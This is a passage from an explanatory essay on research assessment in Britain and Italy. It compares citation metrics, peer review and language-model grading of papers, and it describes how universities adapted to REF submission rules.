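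The link between citations and grades does not look much stronger in later data. Thelwall and colleagues analysed 87,739 articles from REF 2021 and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the unit of assessment. No field had a citation count above which every article was world-leading.

Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, objected that HEFCE had analysed only individual papers and not institutions. The stated purpose of the REF is to assess "the quality of research in UK higher education institutions", and the results that matter are those of a university in a subject. Even if citations are a poor guide to each paper, they could be a good guide to the total if the errors cancel. For every subject in REF 2014, Traag and Waltman compared the percentage of a university's outputs that received four stars with the percentage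 among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.89 in economics, 0.86 in physics and clinical medicine, and 0.83 in chemistry and public health.

These figures are compatible with HEFCE's. Suppose that grades and citations have a correlation of 0.3 for single papers, and that only 5% of the variation in each comes from differences between departments, with the rest coming from differences between papers in the same department. How averaging changes the correlation then depends on how closely the departments' underlying levels on the two measures match.

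| Papers averaged per department | Correlation if the underlying levels match perfectly | Correlation if the underlying levels correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In the middle column, averaging turns a poor indicator into a very good one. In the last column it helps much less, and the correlation can never exceed 0.5, because the departments that do well on citations differ somewhat from those that reviewers rate highly. Both columns start from the same correlation for single papers, so nobody could have told from HEFCE's figures which column applied. Traag and Waltman's figures suggest that physics resembles the middle column. Many subjects look more like the last column or worse, with correlations of 0.49 in computer science, 0.27 in sociology and 0.10 in anthropology. Poor data must explain some of these low correlations, since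 the citation database covered only 61% of outputs in computer science and 49% in anthropology.

Traag and Waltman therefore seem to be right about the level of aggregation, at least for the REF. But their argument doesn't help anyone who has to judge a single paper, such as a hiring committee or a funder assessing one application. They acknowledge this, and regard the low agreement on single papers as a reason not to judge one by metrics alone.

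Averaging doesn't help the Italian exercises much either. Traag and Waltman were considering whether metrics could replace reviewers across a whole subject. The VQR mixed the two methods paper by paper, and Baccini and colleagues reply that errors then cancel only if each university has the same proportion of its papers graded by each method. The rules made that unlikely. Abramo and D'Angelo (2015) explain in *The VQR, Italy's second national research assessment* that universities in the 2004–2010 exercise could ask for reviewers if an article was interdisciplinary, highly specialised or from an emerging area.

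A university strong in new fields would therefore tend to have more of its articles sent to reviewers, who gave lower scores on average than the formula did. Suppose the difference was 0.1 on the VQR's scale from 0 to 1. A university with 25% of its articles sent to reviewers would score 0.02 less than an equally good one with 5%, however many articles each submitted. Baccini and colleagues found that, in both exercises, research areas with more peer review generally had lower average scores. Research in those areas may have been weaker, but the agency could not rule out that its mixture of methods had lowered the scores.

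### How size inflates a correlation

Some studies have reported even higher correlations, often above 0.9, between a university's total number of four-star outputs and its total number of highly cited ones, but these figures are much less impressive than they look.

Suppose a small department has 20 outputs, of which 8 have four stars and 2 are highly cited, and a large one has 400 outputs, of which 120 have four stars and 80 are highly cited. The small department has a higher share of four-star outputs (40% against 30%), but the large one has a higher share of highly cited outputs (20% against 10%). The large department still has far higher totals on both measures because it has 20 times as many outputs. Traag and Waltman showed that size alone can produce a correlation, using 1,000 invented institutions whose quality scores on two measures were unrelated. After they multiplied both scores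 by the institution's size, the correlation rose from about zero to between 0.7 and 0.8. The statistician Karl Pearson warned of a similar problem in 1896.

In mathematics, the correlation in REF 2014 was 0.96 for totals but 0.39 for percentages. The higher figure mostly reflects differences in department size.

Totals still matter because funding depends on them. A university would also want to know how much its own result would change, and a correlation doesn't show this. Traag and Waltman therefore calculated two median differences. They worked out an exchange rate for each subject by dividing its four-star outputs by its highly cited ones. In physics, for instance, one highly cited paper was worth about half a four-star output. They used this rate to predict each university's four-star outputs from its citations, then compared the prediction with the actual grades. They expressed one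 median in percentage points, which suits a league table, and the other as a percentage of the university's actual four-star outputs, which suits a budget.

| Subject | Correlation of totals | Correlation of percentages | Median difference in four-star share | Median difference as a percentage of four-star outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.8 points | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.9 points | 15% |
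| Economics | 0.95 | 0.89 | 5.9 points | 27% |
| Biological sciences | 0.98 | 0.69 | 9.0 points | 32% |
| Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.39 | 5.9 points | 33% |
| Computer science | 0.87 | 0.49 | 7.3 points | 46% |
| Philosophy | 0.83 | 0.42 | 13.6 points | 52% |

Physics and biology have the same correlation for totals, but switching to citations would change the typical department's four-star count by almost three times as large a percentage in biology as in physics. Economics has the highest correlation for percentages in the REF, yet the switch would still change the results of half its departments by more than 27%. Part of the reason may be that a constant gap between two measures doesn't affect their correlation but does affect a budget.

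### If the panels graded everything again

Reviewers would also disagree with themselves if they repeated the exercise, so a difference of 12% may be less large than it sounds. Nobody has repeated it, so Traag and Waltman simulated what might happen. They gave every output a hidden value and assumed that reviewers perceive this value multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. An output gets four stars if its perceived value is above a threshold. For each university, they set the general level of the hidden values so that the model would reproduce the university's actual share of four-star grades. They then simulated the grading 1,000 times, each time drawing a plausible hidden value for each output given its actual grade, applying a new random error, and grading the output again.

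In many subjects, the typical university's number of four-star outputs changed by 10% to 15%. Traag and Waltman estimate that a four-star output brought in about £10,000 a year in England in 2017–18. A department with 40 of them would have gained or lost between £40,000 and £60,000 a year if different but equally good reviewers had read the same papers. The differences are similar in the opening example, where two independent gradings of a department with 50 outputs would typically differ by about 12% in the number of four-star grades, and with 100 outputs by about 9%. Departments of this size are common. The average submission to REF 2014 had 54 outputs in philosophy and 86 in computer science, compared with 432 in clinical medicine.

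In physics, then, citations differed from the actual grades about as much as a second round of reviewing might have. Judging by agreement alone, Traag and Waltman concluded that metrics could be an alternative to reviewers in physics, and perhaps in clinical medicine and public health. They did not recommend switching, partly because researchers might start to pursue citations instead of good research.

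However, Traag and Waltman had no data on the size of reviewers' errors, so their simulation assumed a low level and a high one. Within a department, the low level of error corresponds to a reliability of about 0.91 and the high level to 0.5. The low level looks far too optimistic. The reliability of 0.5 is close to the shaky estimate of 0.51 for two gradings in the same REF unit, and still higher than the roughly 0.4 that the Italian data suggested for a pair of reviewers.

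The choice matters because citations look better the worse we assume reviewers to be. If reviewers are very inconsistent, almost any sensible indicator will agree with them as well as they agree with each other. That might justify saving the money spent on reviewing, but it gives us little reason to trust the indicator. The simulation also gives every output an independent error. It doesn't model blind spots that reviewers share, so it can only estimate how much luck affects the results.

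### Two real reviewers in Italy

ANVUR's experiments used two reviewers for each article, which produced the data that Britain lacked. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) used 4,560 of the articles from the 2011–2014 exercise, submitted by 78 universities. Each reviewer had scored originality, rigour and impact from 1 to 10, so an article's score could range from 3 to 30.

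Traag and colleagues randomly labelled each article's two reviewers as first and second. They then measured how well the second reviewer's scores, citations and journal indicators each agreed with the first reviewer's scores. This was fairer than ANVUR's own comparison, which favoured the metrics by comparing them with a grade that drew on both reviewers.

For single articles, the metrics and the second reviewer each typically differed from the first reviewer by about 3 points. Averaging the scores of each university in each research area made the differences smaller, so some of the errors canceled. In most areas, the metrics still agreed with the first set of reviewers about as well as the second set did. The clearest exception was physics, where the two sets of reviewers typically differed by 1 point, while citations differed from the first set by 1.9. In Britain, physics had been the best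 case for replacing reviewers with citations.

Traag and colleagues point out that a real assessment uses more than one reviewer for each article, which should make peer review more consistent than it was in their data. They also note that the journal or the citation count may have influenced reviewers, in which case some of the agreement between metrics and peer review came from that influence. Two of the three authors worked for ANVUR, which had an interest in the result.

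The sample is also small. It averages 58 articles per university, spread over about ten research areas, so many of the groups contain only a handful. Luck will dominate comparisons between such small groups, so two methods can look equally good even if one has a consistent bias. The full exercise had about 12 times as many articles, which would reduce the random errors to less than a third. Any consistent difference between reviewers and metrics would then be easier to detect, and the metrics might no longer perform as well as a second set of reviewers.

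There is also a statistical reason for caution. Traag and colleagues used a regression line to turn each metric into a predicted score. If a metric contained no information, the line would predict the average score for every university, and that prediction would usually be close if most universities had similar averages.

### Errors that do not cancel

A university can lower its own score by submitting the wrong papers. Abramo and D'Angelo report their earlier estimate that, in the Italian exercise for 2004–2010, poor selection in the sciences left universities' scores 23% to 32% below the best they could have achieved. They judged the selections by citation indicators, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been good papers that few people cited. But if a university really does choose badly, it will do so for all its professors, and averaging over more papers won't remove the error.

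Reviewers also consistently put strong departments further ahead than citations do. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, converted citation scores for 73,612 articles from REF 2021 to the four-point scale used for grades. In almost every field, the best departments led on both measures, but by less on citations. Oxford was one of the extreme cases in physics in REF 2014. According to Traag and Waltman, it would have had 22% fewer four-star outputs if citations had decided the grades, whereas luck in their low-error simulation changed its total by between −14% and +9%.

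There are two possible explanations. Citations are a noisy measure of quality, and noise shrinks the gaps between departments, as it did in the opening example. If this is the full explanation, the reviewers are right and citations underrate the best departments. Alternatively, reviewers may grade a paper more generously when they see a famous university on the first page. Thelwall and colleagues favour the first explanation, but acknowledge that it assumes the reviewers' grades are correct. A larger sample wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both effects would persist in it.

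The same problem affects the evidence on gender. HEFCE found that among papers with equal metrics, women's were less likely than men's to have received four stars in psychology, computer science, architecture and economics. Thelwall and colleagues found that grading by citations would have helped women slightly overall. Reviewers may undervalue women's papers in some subjects, or citations may overvalue them. HEFCE ran the test in 36 units, so one or two of its four results could also be due to chance.

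Panel members are especially likely to share errors if they think alike. Co-authors may be excellent judges, but they are likely to favour the same methods and so make the same mistakes. *Is the panel fair?* (2024) proposes checking whether panel members have written papers together, directly or through mutual co-authors, more often than one would expect. This can reveal ties that a list of members' universities would miss. The paper tests the method on the economics, statistics and business panels in three Italian exercises. In the first two, ANVUR's board chose some members from respondents to a public call and others from outside it, in undisclosed proportions.

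The most direct evidence that connections matter comes from the REF's scores for research environment, which don't grade papers. *Determinants of quality of research environment* (Pinar and Unlu, 2020) found that, across all subjects together, departments scored higher in REF 2014 if someone from their university was on the panel, even after allowing for department size, research income and number of completed doctorates. When subjects were analysed separately, the advantage was statistically significant in only 4 of 36 units. In chemistry it was 0.307 stars, equivalent to raising 31% of a department's environment profile by one star.

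Four of 36 units is not many, since chance alone would produce one or two. The pattern is much stronger for the Russell Group, an association of 24 large research universities. Its members scored significantly higher in 14 units, and in modern languages the difference was 0.405 stars. Pinar and Unlu found neither effect in the other 18 units, and they suggest that the panels' training against bias had worked there.

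Some of these advantages may have been deserved. Panels also read a written statement from each department, which may explain a gap between two engineering departments. Pinar and Unlu's model predicted almost identical scores for Cambridge (3.24) and Leeds (3.23) from the departments' figures, but Cambridge received 3.75 and Leeds 3.3. Cambridge's statement listed 12 conferences its staff had organised and 30 editorial posts, while Leeds listed 4 and 20. The REF is also more likely to want someone from a good department on a panel. The figures don't show whether a department's reputation misled reviewers or was earned.

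Pinar and Unlu expected that adding a statement about the whole university could strengthen any effect of reputation. In REF 2029, that statement will count for 12% of the overall result. If a famous name adds 0.3 stars to the statement's score, every department in the university will gain about 0.04 stars overall, and averaging across departments will not reduce this gain.

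## What does it prove when a language model agrees with the grades?

Citations take years to accumulate, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can grade a new paper within seconds. It has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text, and if someone gives it the paper and the REF's criteria, it will return a star grade with reasons. This is attractive because REF 2021 cost £471 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029*.

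Researchers usually test a model's grades by correlating them with the panels' grades. But random error in the panels' grades lowers the correlation, so a good model looks worse than it is. The panels' grades probably also contain some shared bias, and a bad model can look better than it is by reproducing that bias.

### What noise and bias do to a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of random error in 1904. His attenuation formula is

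observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where the true correlation is the one we would see if neither measure had any random error. Imagine software that measures the quality of papers perfectly. Its reliability is 1, and so is its true correlation with the grades if they contain no bias. If the grades have a reliability of 0.5, close to the rough estimate for two gradings in the same REF unit, the observed correlation will be √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. With a reliability of 0.4, roughly that of a pair of Italian reviewers, it will be 0.63.

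A second panel's grades would contain random error too, so the two panels would correlate at only 0.5, which is lower than the perfect software's correlation with the first panel. Agreement between humans therefore doesn't limit how well software can agree with them.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how well software would correlate with grades free of random error. If it correlates at 0.5 with grades that have a reliability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.71. But even grades free of random error would still contain any bias that the reviewers share.

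Suppose that differences in real quality contribute a variance of 1 to the grades, that a taste for prestigious journals contributes 0.5, and that random error contributes 1.5. Suppose also that prestige has nothing to do with quality. A second panel would have the same taste, so the reliability of the grades is (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5 again. Three programs, none of which makes any random errors, would then get these results:

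| What the program measures | Correlation with the grades | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Quality and prestige, mixed as the panel mixes them | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Prestige alone | 0.41 | 0.00 |

A funder that chose the program with the highest correlation would pick the one that copies the panel's bias over the one that is always right. Even the program that uses only prestige has a correlation of 0.41, which correcting for attenuation would raise to 0.58. The example is extreme, because prestige is presumably related to quality in reality, but a funder couldn't tell how extreme from the correlations alone.

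### Software trained on the panels' grades

Before language models became widely available, Thelwall and colleagues used the 148,977 provisional grades from REF 2021 to test an older kind of machine learning. Their programs found patterns in articles the panels had graded, then used those patterns to predict the grades of other articles. The programs used about 1,000 facts about each article, including its citations, its journal, its authors' track record, and words and phrases from the title and abstract.

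Under the most ambitious plan, the panels would read all the articles from the two most recent years and a random half of the older ones, and the software would grade the rest. The software was accurate enough to consider in only eight units, mostly in medicine and the sciences, where it predicted 65% to 72% of grades correctly. In the arts and humanities, its predictions were hardly better than guesses. The plan would have saved reviewers from reading 12,639 articles, less than a tenth of all outputs.

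An accuracy of 65% to 72% is less bad than it sounds, because Thelwall and colleagues later estimated that two separate gradings in the same unit would match only about 70% of the time, though that figure is shaky. But the 2022 report called the effect on universities "much too large to be acceptable". Small submissions could gain or lose up to 25% on the articles that the software graded, or 8% when articles graded by people were included. For large submissions, the shift could reach 6%, or 2% overall. Universities' predicted and actual totals still had correlations of 0.945 to 0.998, which is another case of size inflating a correlation.

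Whether 8% is too much depends on the alternative. In Traag and Waltman's simulation, repeating the peer review often changed a university's four-star count by more than that. In the most predictable units, the software also changed large universities' results less than they would have changed if the panels had saved work by reading half of the outputs and doubling the scores. A stronger objection is that the software's errors tended to favour small submissions and those with low scores, as expected from a noisy measure that shrinks the gaps between departments, so a strong department would have had good reason to complain.

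The software's use of text is more worrying. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that it mainly used titles, abstracts and keywords to detect whether an article had the style of a prestigious journal. In some fields, it may also have learned the names of respected methods, such as the randomised trial, and that panels tended to grade qualitative research low. It could not judge whether a finding mattered or the authors had applied a method properly. Yet journals were poor guides to the grades, as no journal with more than 50 submitted articles got the same grade for all of them.

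The report also tested having the software grade only the articles it could predict with at least 85% accuracy. The panels graded a batch, the software learned from those grades and selected the articles it found hardest to predict for the panels to grade next, and the cycle repeated. That left 3,688 articles for the software, which would have saved the work of about 25 of the roughly 1,000 reviewers. The report advised against using the predictions for grading and recommended a pilot in the next exercise.

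### Testing models without the article grades

A language model can grade articles without being given any of the panels' grades. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) tested Gemma 3, a Google model small enough to download, on the titles and abstracts of 104,187 articles from REF 2021. The model's instructions were a light paraphrase of those given to the panels. Gemma graded each article five times in separate sessions, and Thelwall averaged the five grades.

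Gemma's grades had an average correlation of 0.239 with the measure of quality that Thelwall used. Two larger models from OpenAI, ChatGPT 4o-mini and ChatGPT 4o, had reached 0.252 and 0.285. By the definitions in the first section, Gemma was very reliable, because it gave 95.7% of the articles the same grade all five times, but not very valid, because its grades correlated only weakly with the measure of quality.

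These correlations look weak, but Thelwall did not have the articles' own grades. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) explains that REF policy was to destroy them. Researchers therefore give every article its department's average grade as a stand-in. If a department averaged 3.2 stars, its best and worst articles both count as 3.2.

Thelwall thinks this probably lowers the correlations. Suppose the articles' own grades had a reliability of 0.5, departments were large enough for their averages to contain almost no random error, and a model could tell departments apart only by the quality of their articles. The effect would then depend on how much of the variation in grades is between departments.

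| Share of the variation in grades that lies between departments | Correlation of a perfect judge of quality with the stand-in | Correlation with articles' own grades implied by a result of 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.32 |

ChatGPT 4o's 0.285 is a mediocre result if departments differ a lot, but if they differ little, it could be an excellent one, close to the limit of 0.71 set by noise in the grades.

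But the stand-in can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a program cannot assess quality but can identify which department wrote an article, and gives every article that department's average grade. Its scores would correlate perfectly with the stand-in. If 10% of the variation in grades lies between departments, their correlation with the articles' own grades would be only 0.32, and the program could not rank two papers from the same department at all. Thelwall and Yang allow for this when they write that a higher correlation with the stand-in implies a higher one with the real grades "in the absence of bias". The models were not given authors' names or universities, but an abstract that describes a huge clinical trial or time on an expensive telescope contains strong clues about the department.

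A test that gives all of a department's articles the same value cannot show whether the models can pick out the department's better papers, which is what someone using the models on single articles would most want to know.

### A guess from the abstract

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) avoided the stand-in by using a department's internal reviews, which it carries out to prepare for the REF. At the University of Sheffield's School of Information, two colleagues read each output, and then a small team agrees on a rating. With the staff's permission, Langfeldt and colleagues obtained the ratings and reports for 58 journal articles. They removed author and journal names from the full texts and had ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash grade each article 30 times.

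The models' average grades correlated positively and moderately with the school's ratings. Every article had its own rating, so a model could succeed only by distinguishing between papers from a single school. This makes the study better evidence on single articles than the large studies are. But with only 58 articles, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.60. The school's reviewers may also share tastes, and they are probably less senior than REF panel members.

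The correlations were moderate whether the models read the whole article or only its title and abstract. In earlier studies, ChatGPT did slightly better without the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models are guessing the grade rather than evaluating the research. ChatGPT's reports also support this conclusion. They were general and repetitive and included unrequested suggestions for improvement, whereas the school's reviewers made specific comments that drew on knowledge of the field.

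A guess can still be useful, for example for roughly ranking a long list of papers. But an abstract is the authors' own account of what they did, so a program that reads only abstracts must give two papers with the same abstract the same grade, even if one has a fatal mistake in its analysis.

### Why environment statements look easier

The highest correlations come from the statements in which departments describe their research environment. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to score 1,872 statements from REF 2021. They told it to act as "a very strict academic expert" because earlier experiments had shown that it otherwise gave four stars too often. The correlation between its scores and the panels' was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 units and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. They also tried the newer ChatGPT 5 on the 58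 statements in the unit for communication, media and library studies, where the correlation was 0.81.

The correlations for environments and articles aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models judge environments three times as well. The REF published the panels' environment score for each submission, whereas the researchers needed a stand-in for article grades. By the attenuation formula, a correlation of 0.81 is possible only if the panels' environment scores have a reliability of at least 0.81², or about 0.66. If the grades for individual articles have a reliability of 0.5, nobody could have got a correlation of 0.81 for articles, even with those grades.

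Shared bias is also a more serious possibility here. Panels have complained that they struggle to separate the quality of an environment from the quality of the writing about it, and a language model is at least as likely to be swayed by good writing. Kousha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the mix of topics in the statements accounted for about 59% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.77. The program used in that study did not judge quality, though unlike ChatGPT it learned from the scores. The statements also describe identifiable universities, whose reputations may have influenced the panels, and the results have been public since 2022, so ChatGPT 5's training data may have included some of them. Kousha and colleagues doubt that anyone would consider even their strongest results close enough to justify handing over the task.

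### As good as one more reviewer?

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and related fields, and publishes each expert's ratings. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to compare a model with the experts and the experts with each other. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the complete papers and the experts' guidelines, and asked it for an overall rating of each paper from 0 to 100.

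On 45 papers, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average. Rank correlation compares only the order of the papers. Klotzbücher and colleagues adjusted the 0.52 to 0.44 to estimate how well the model would agree with one expert. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.43, although with so few papers the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

The ceiling for a model's agreement with one expert is √0.43, or 0.66, by the attenuation formula. Klotzbücher and colleagues instead use the agreement between experts as the ceiling, which is lower. GPT-5 Pro did about as well as another expert would have, so it has considerable room for improvement.

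The result also depends on the choice of statistic. The ordinary correlation, which takes account of how far apart the ratings are, was 0.57 between experts but only 0.34 between the model and the experts' average. On average, GPT-5 Pro rated papers 6 points higher than the experts did, and it avoided extreme ratings. This may not matter to someone who wants a shortlist, but it would matter to a panel that has to decide which papers are above a fixed boundary.

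Klotzbücher and colleagues told the model to ignore authors' names and institutions, but it may have used them anyway. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attached different names and universities to economics papers. The language models favoured elite institutions, and prominent men over prominent women. If human experts share these preferences, the bias will raise their agreement with the model.

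Newer models may well agree more closely with experts. That would leave less room for random error in their scores, but it would not show whether they had become better at recognising good research or at predicting what reviewers like.

### Hullman's objection

One way to avoid reviewers' biases is to have software check the research itself for signs of credibility, such as whether the researchers registered their analysis in advance or whether the result holds under a different statistical model. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) examines 23 recent papers that connect such signs to research quality. Hullman argues that many of them assume the signs indicate good science and show only that software can detect them.

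Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether its references exist and its code produces the reported numbers. A paper that fails these checks has a problem whatever its other merits. Epistemic filtering uses signs of rigour to rank or reject papers, and Hullman thinks nobody has justified those signs well enough to use them this way.

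Replication, in which someone repeats a study with new data, can miss a real effect if the study was too small to detect it reliably. It can also seem to confirm a false effect every time if each repetition contains the same mistake. In machine learning, for example, a model may keep outscoring other models because the test questions were in its training data. Using advance registration as a filter penalises exploratory work, in which researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

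Hullman therefore asks the developers of review tools to state what a sign is meant to reveal, which decision it should inform, and when it would mislead. In a worked example based on psychology studies, a successful replication helped in judging whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but it added nothing to what one could already assume about whether the effect went in the reported direction. Anyone who treated replication only as a sign of "quality" would miss this difference, because the term is too vague to separate the two questions.

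People use the same signs without stating any assumptions, but there is reason to hold software to a higher standard. A thousand reviewers use the signs in different ways, so some of their errors cancel. A single program would apply one rule to all 185,000 outputs in a national assessment, so its mistakes would become a shared bias. Authors would also find a single rule easier to learn and game.

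Hullman does not want to ban AI from reviewing, and there is a good case for limited use. A model could check references and rerun code, which is tedious work that people often skip. It could also act as a second reader. If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.43, as at The Unjournal, averaging them with those of an equally good reader would raise the reliability to 0.60, and the model would cost only a few dollars a paper. If the model shared the reviewer's biases, the gain would be smaller and the average would seem more trustworthy than it was. In their 2022 report, Thelwall and colleagues preferred a similar role for their software, with panels using its predictions to break ties or to check their grades for consistency.

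In all of these uses, a person makes the final decision, which is also what people in British universities seem to want. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* summarises a report on AI in the REF, in which focus groups agreed that human oversight must remain central. Hullman doubts that human oversight is a sufficient safeguard. Busy people tend to accept software's output, and even a sceptical reviewer will spend more time on the problems it has flagged than on those it has missed.

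### What REF 2029 allows

REF 2029 confines AI to internal administration, so panels cannot use it even as a tie-breaker. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) sets similar but more detailed limits for reviewers. They may use AI to polish the language of a review or look up a topic, but not to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise a proposal so they can avoid reading it in full. These bans apply even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer.

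Opinion within universities would make a looser rule difficult. Times Higher Education reported that three-quarters of almost 400 academics and other staff surveyed strongly disagreed with letting REF panels use AI to assess outputs. In December 2026, Catriona Firth of Research England told the magazine that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI, given how much money depends on it. She also said that the exercise after 2029 would not adopt anything radically different until the funders had tested it (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026).

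The REF team could test a model in 2029 without affecting anyone's funding. It could run the model alongside the panels, keep the model's grades from them, and compare the two sets of grades afterwards. It would have to make the comparison before destroying the panels' grades for individual articles. Otherwise, researchers preparing for the next exercise will again have only departmental averages to work with.

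## What do universities and researchers do when money follows the grade?

A university can raise its grades by doing better research, but that is slow. It can also change what the panels see, and British universities have been learning how to do this since 1986. Many changes to the rules responded to something universities did in an earlier exercise. *Review of the Research Excellence Framework* (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018) traces those changes up to 2014, and the last two rows of this table bring them up to date.

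| Exercise | Whose work counted | Outputs required |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The department's as a whole | Five per department |
| 1989 | All academic staff | Two per person |
| 1992 | Staff the university chose | Two publications and two other outputs per person |
| 1996 to 2014 | Staff the university chose | Up to four per person |
| 2021 | Everyone with significant responsibility for research | An average of 2.5 per full-time post, with one to five per person |
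| 2029 | The department's, with no minimum per person | An average of 2.5 per full-time post, with a recommended maximum of five per person |

### Leaving weaker staff out

From 1992, universities could choose which staff to submit, and a department could sometimes earn more by submitting fewer people. Each department received a single grade, and the funding formula multiplied the number of people submitted by three for a grade 4 and by four for a grade 5. If a department submitted all 20 of its researchers and got a grade 4, it would earn 60 units. If it left out its four weakest researchers and got a grade 5, it would earn 64.

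In 2008 the funding bodies replaced the single grade with a quality profile, so a weak researcher no longer reduced the funding that colleagues earned. But departments still had a reason to leave people out. Suppose 20 people submit 80 outputs, of which 24 deserve four stars, and five of the 20 have written only two-star papers. Under England's current weights, leaving those five out would lose the department no funding and would raise its four-star share from 30% to 40%, which looks much better in a league table.

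REF 2014 gave universities another reason to leave researchers out. A department that submitted fewer than 15 full-time staff had to provide two impact case studies, and one that submitted 15 to 24.99 had to provide three. The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the exercise for the government, reports in *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (2016) that some universities kept their staff numbers just below these thresholds. A good researcher could therefore be left out because the department had only two good case studies.

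According to Stern, the panels assessed the work of about 50,000 academics, out of as many as 145,000 who might have been doing research. Universities selected 67% of eligible men and 51% of eligible women for submission. The review recommended that universities submit all research-active staff, and REF 2021 largely adopted this. The number of staff submitted rose to 76,132, according to *Research Evaluation*, a Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) collection by Bekhradnia, Hillman and colleagues.

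A university could no longer leave a researcher out, but it could give that person a teaching-only contract. Sir Gareth Roberts had warned of this in his 2003 review of the system, saying that compulsory submission could lead to "an even more damaging form of games-playing". He recommended that departments submit at least 80% of their staff, but England's funding body did not adopt this. When Stern revived the idea of including everyone, Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2016) noted that critics again expected it to separate research and teaching careers.

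The warning was reasonable, because Arnold and colleagues found that universities were already moving academics to teaching-only contracts, or threatening to, when they judged their research too weak for the REF. The submission figures don't show how many people lost their research time because of the new rule. Losing it was probably worse than being left out in 2014, because academics left out then could still do better research before the next exercise.

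### Hiring just before the census date

In REF 2014, a researcher's papers counted for whichever university employed the researcher on a fixed census date. A university could get credit for four finished papers by hiring their author a few weeks before that date. By the rough (and probably high) estimate in the first section, four papers rated four-star would now be worth about £50,000 a year until the next exercise, enough to cover much of a salary.

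Universities told Stern that others had recruited key researchers shortly before the census date, which also pushed up those researchers' pay. Some universities had given part-time contracts to researchers who were based abroad and played very little part in the university's work. It's hard to tell how common this was. After the 1992 exercise, a study for the funding council concluded that people had probably exaggerated how much researchers were moving between universities.

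Stern proposed that a paper should stay with the university that employed its author when a journal accepted it. Under the compromise adopted for REF 2021, both the old and the new employer could count the paper if its author moved, as Coe explains on the higher education site Wonkhe. The old employer kept credit for work it had paid for, but the new employer still had a reason to hire researchers for papers they had already finished.

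In the 2029 assessment, a paper will count for the university that has a "substantive link" to it, although researchers who write books and other long works can take them to a new employer for up to five years. The funding bodies will also count staff over two academic years, so someone who arrives in the final month should add very little to a department's staff count.

This rule does more than any earlier one to stop universities from hiring researchers for their past papers, but it has drawbacks. A young researcher applying for a job brings no papers that the new university can submit, apart from the exceptions for long works. A university that lets a productive researcher go can keep the papers, so it has less to lose. Tanner (2016), in *Reshaping the REF balloon*, was fairly relaxed about this, remarking that footballers don't take their trophies to their next club. The comparison is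 fair if the grant is a prize for past work, but universities spend it on future research, and the person most likely to do that research well may have left.

Tanner's broader point was that restricting one part of the REF shifts problems to another, which fits the history of the rules rather well.

### Choosing papers by mock review

Once universities had to submit everyone, they had to choose which papers to submit rather than which people. Many universities hold a rehearsal in which colleagues grade each other's work by the REF criteria. These rehearsals were already expensive in 2014. Of the £212 million that universities spent on preparing submissions, £76 million went on departments' review groups and the academics who led the preparations. The panels' time cost only £19 million.

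Internal reviewers are unlikely to be more consistent than the panels they imitate, and at Durham they often disagreed. They also have to guess what the panels will like, and their guesses may determine which work the panels read.

Interdisciplinary research is probably the best example. Stern reports that 8.4% of British articles were among the most interdisciplinary tenth in the world, compared with 6.4% of the outputs submitted to the REF. The panels gave interdisciplinary outputs about the same grades as others, so universities may have been guarding against a prejudice the panels didn't have. But if universities submitted only their best interdisciplinary papers, equal grades could still hide some prejudice. Either way, researchers could see that such work was less likely to be submitted.

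The two reforms of 2021 were meant to make selection less personal. Universities would submit fewer papers for each post, and some people could contribute more than others. For 2029, the funding bodies planned to go further and remove both the minimum and maximum number of papers per researcher. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* (2025) reported that on 10 December 2025, after a three-month pause in preparations, they abandoned the plan to remove the maximum.

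A department with 40 full-time researchers must submit 100 outputs. In 2021, all 40 had to contribute at least one, so no more than 15 people could contribute the maximum of five. Under the abandoned plan, five people could have supplied all 100, so the department would have had a strong reason to concentrate its money and attention on them. Under the final rule, it needs at least 20 contributors, unless it can explain why it has exceeded the limit of five outputs per person.

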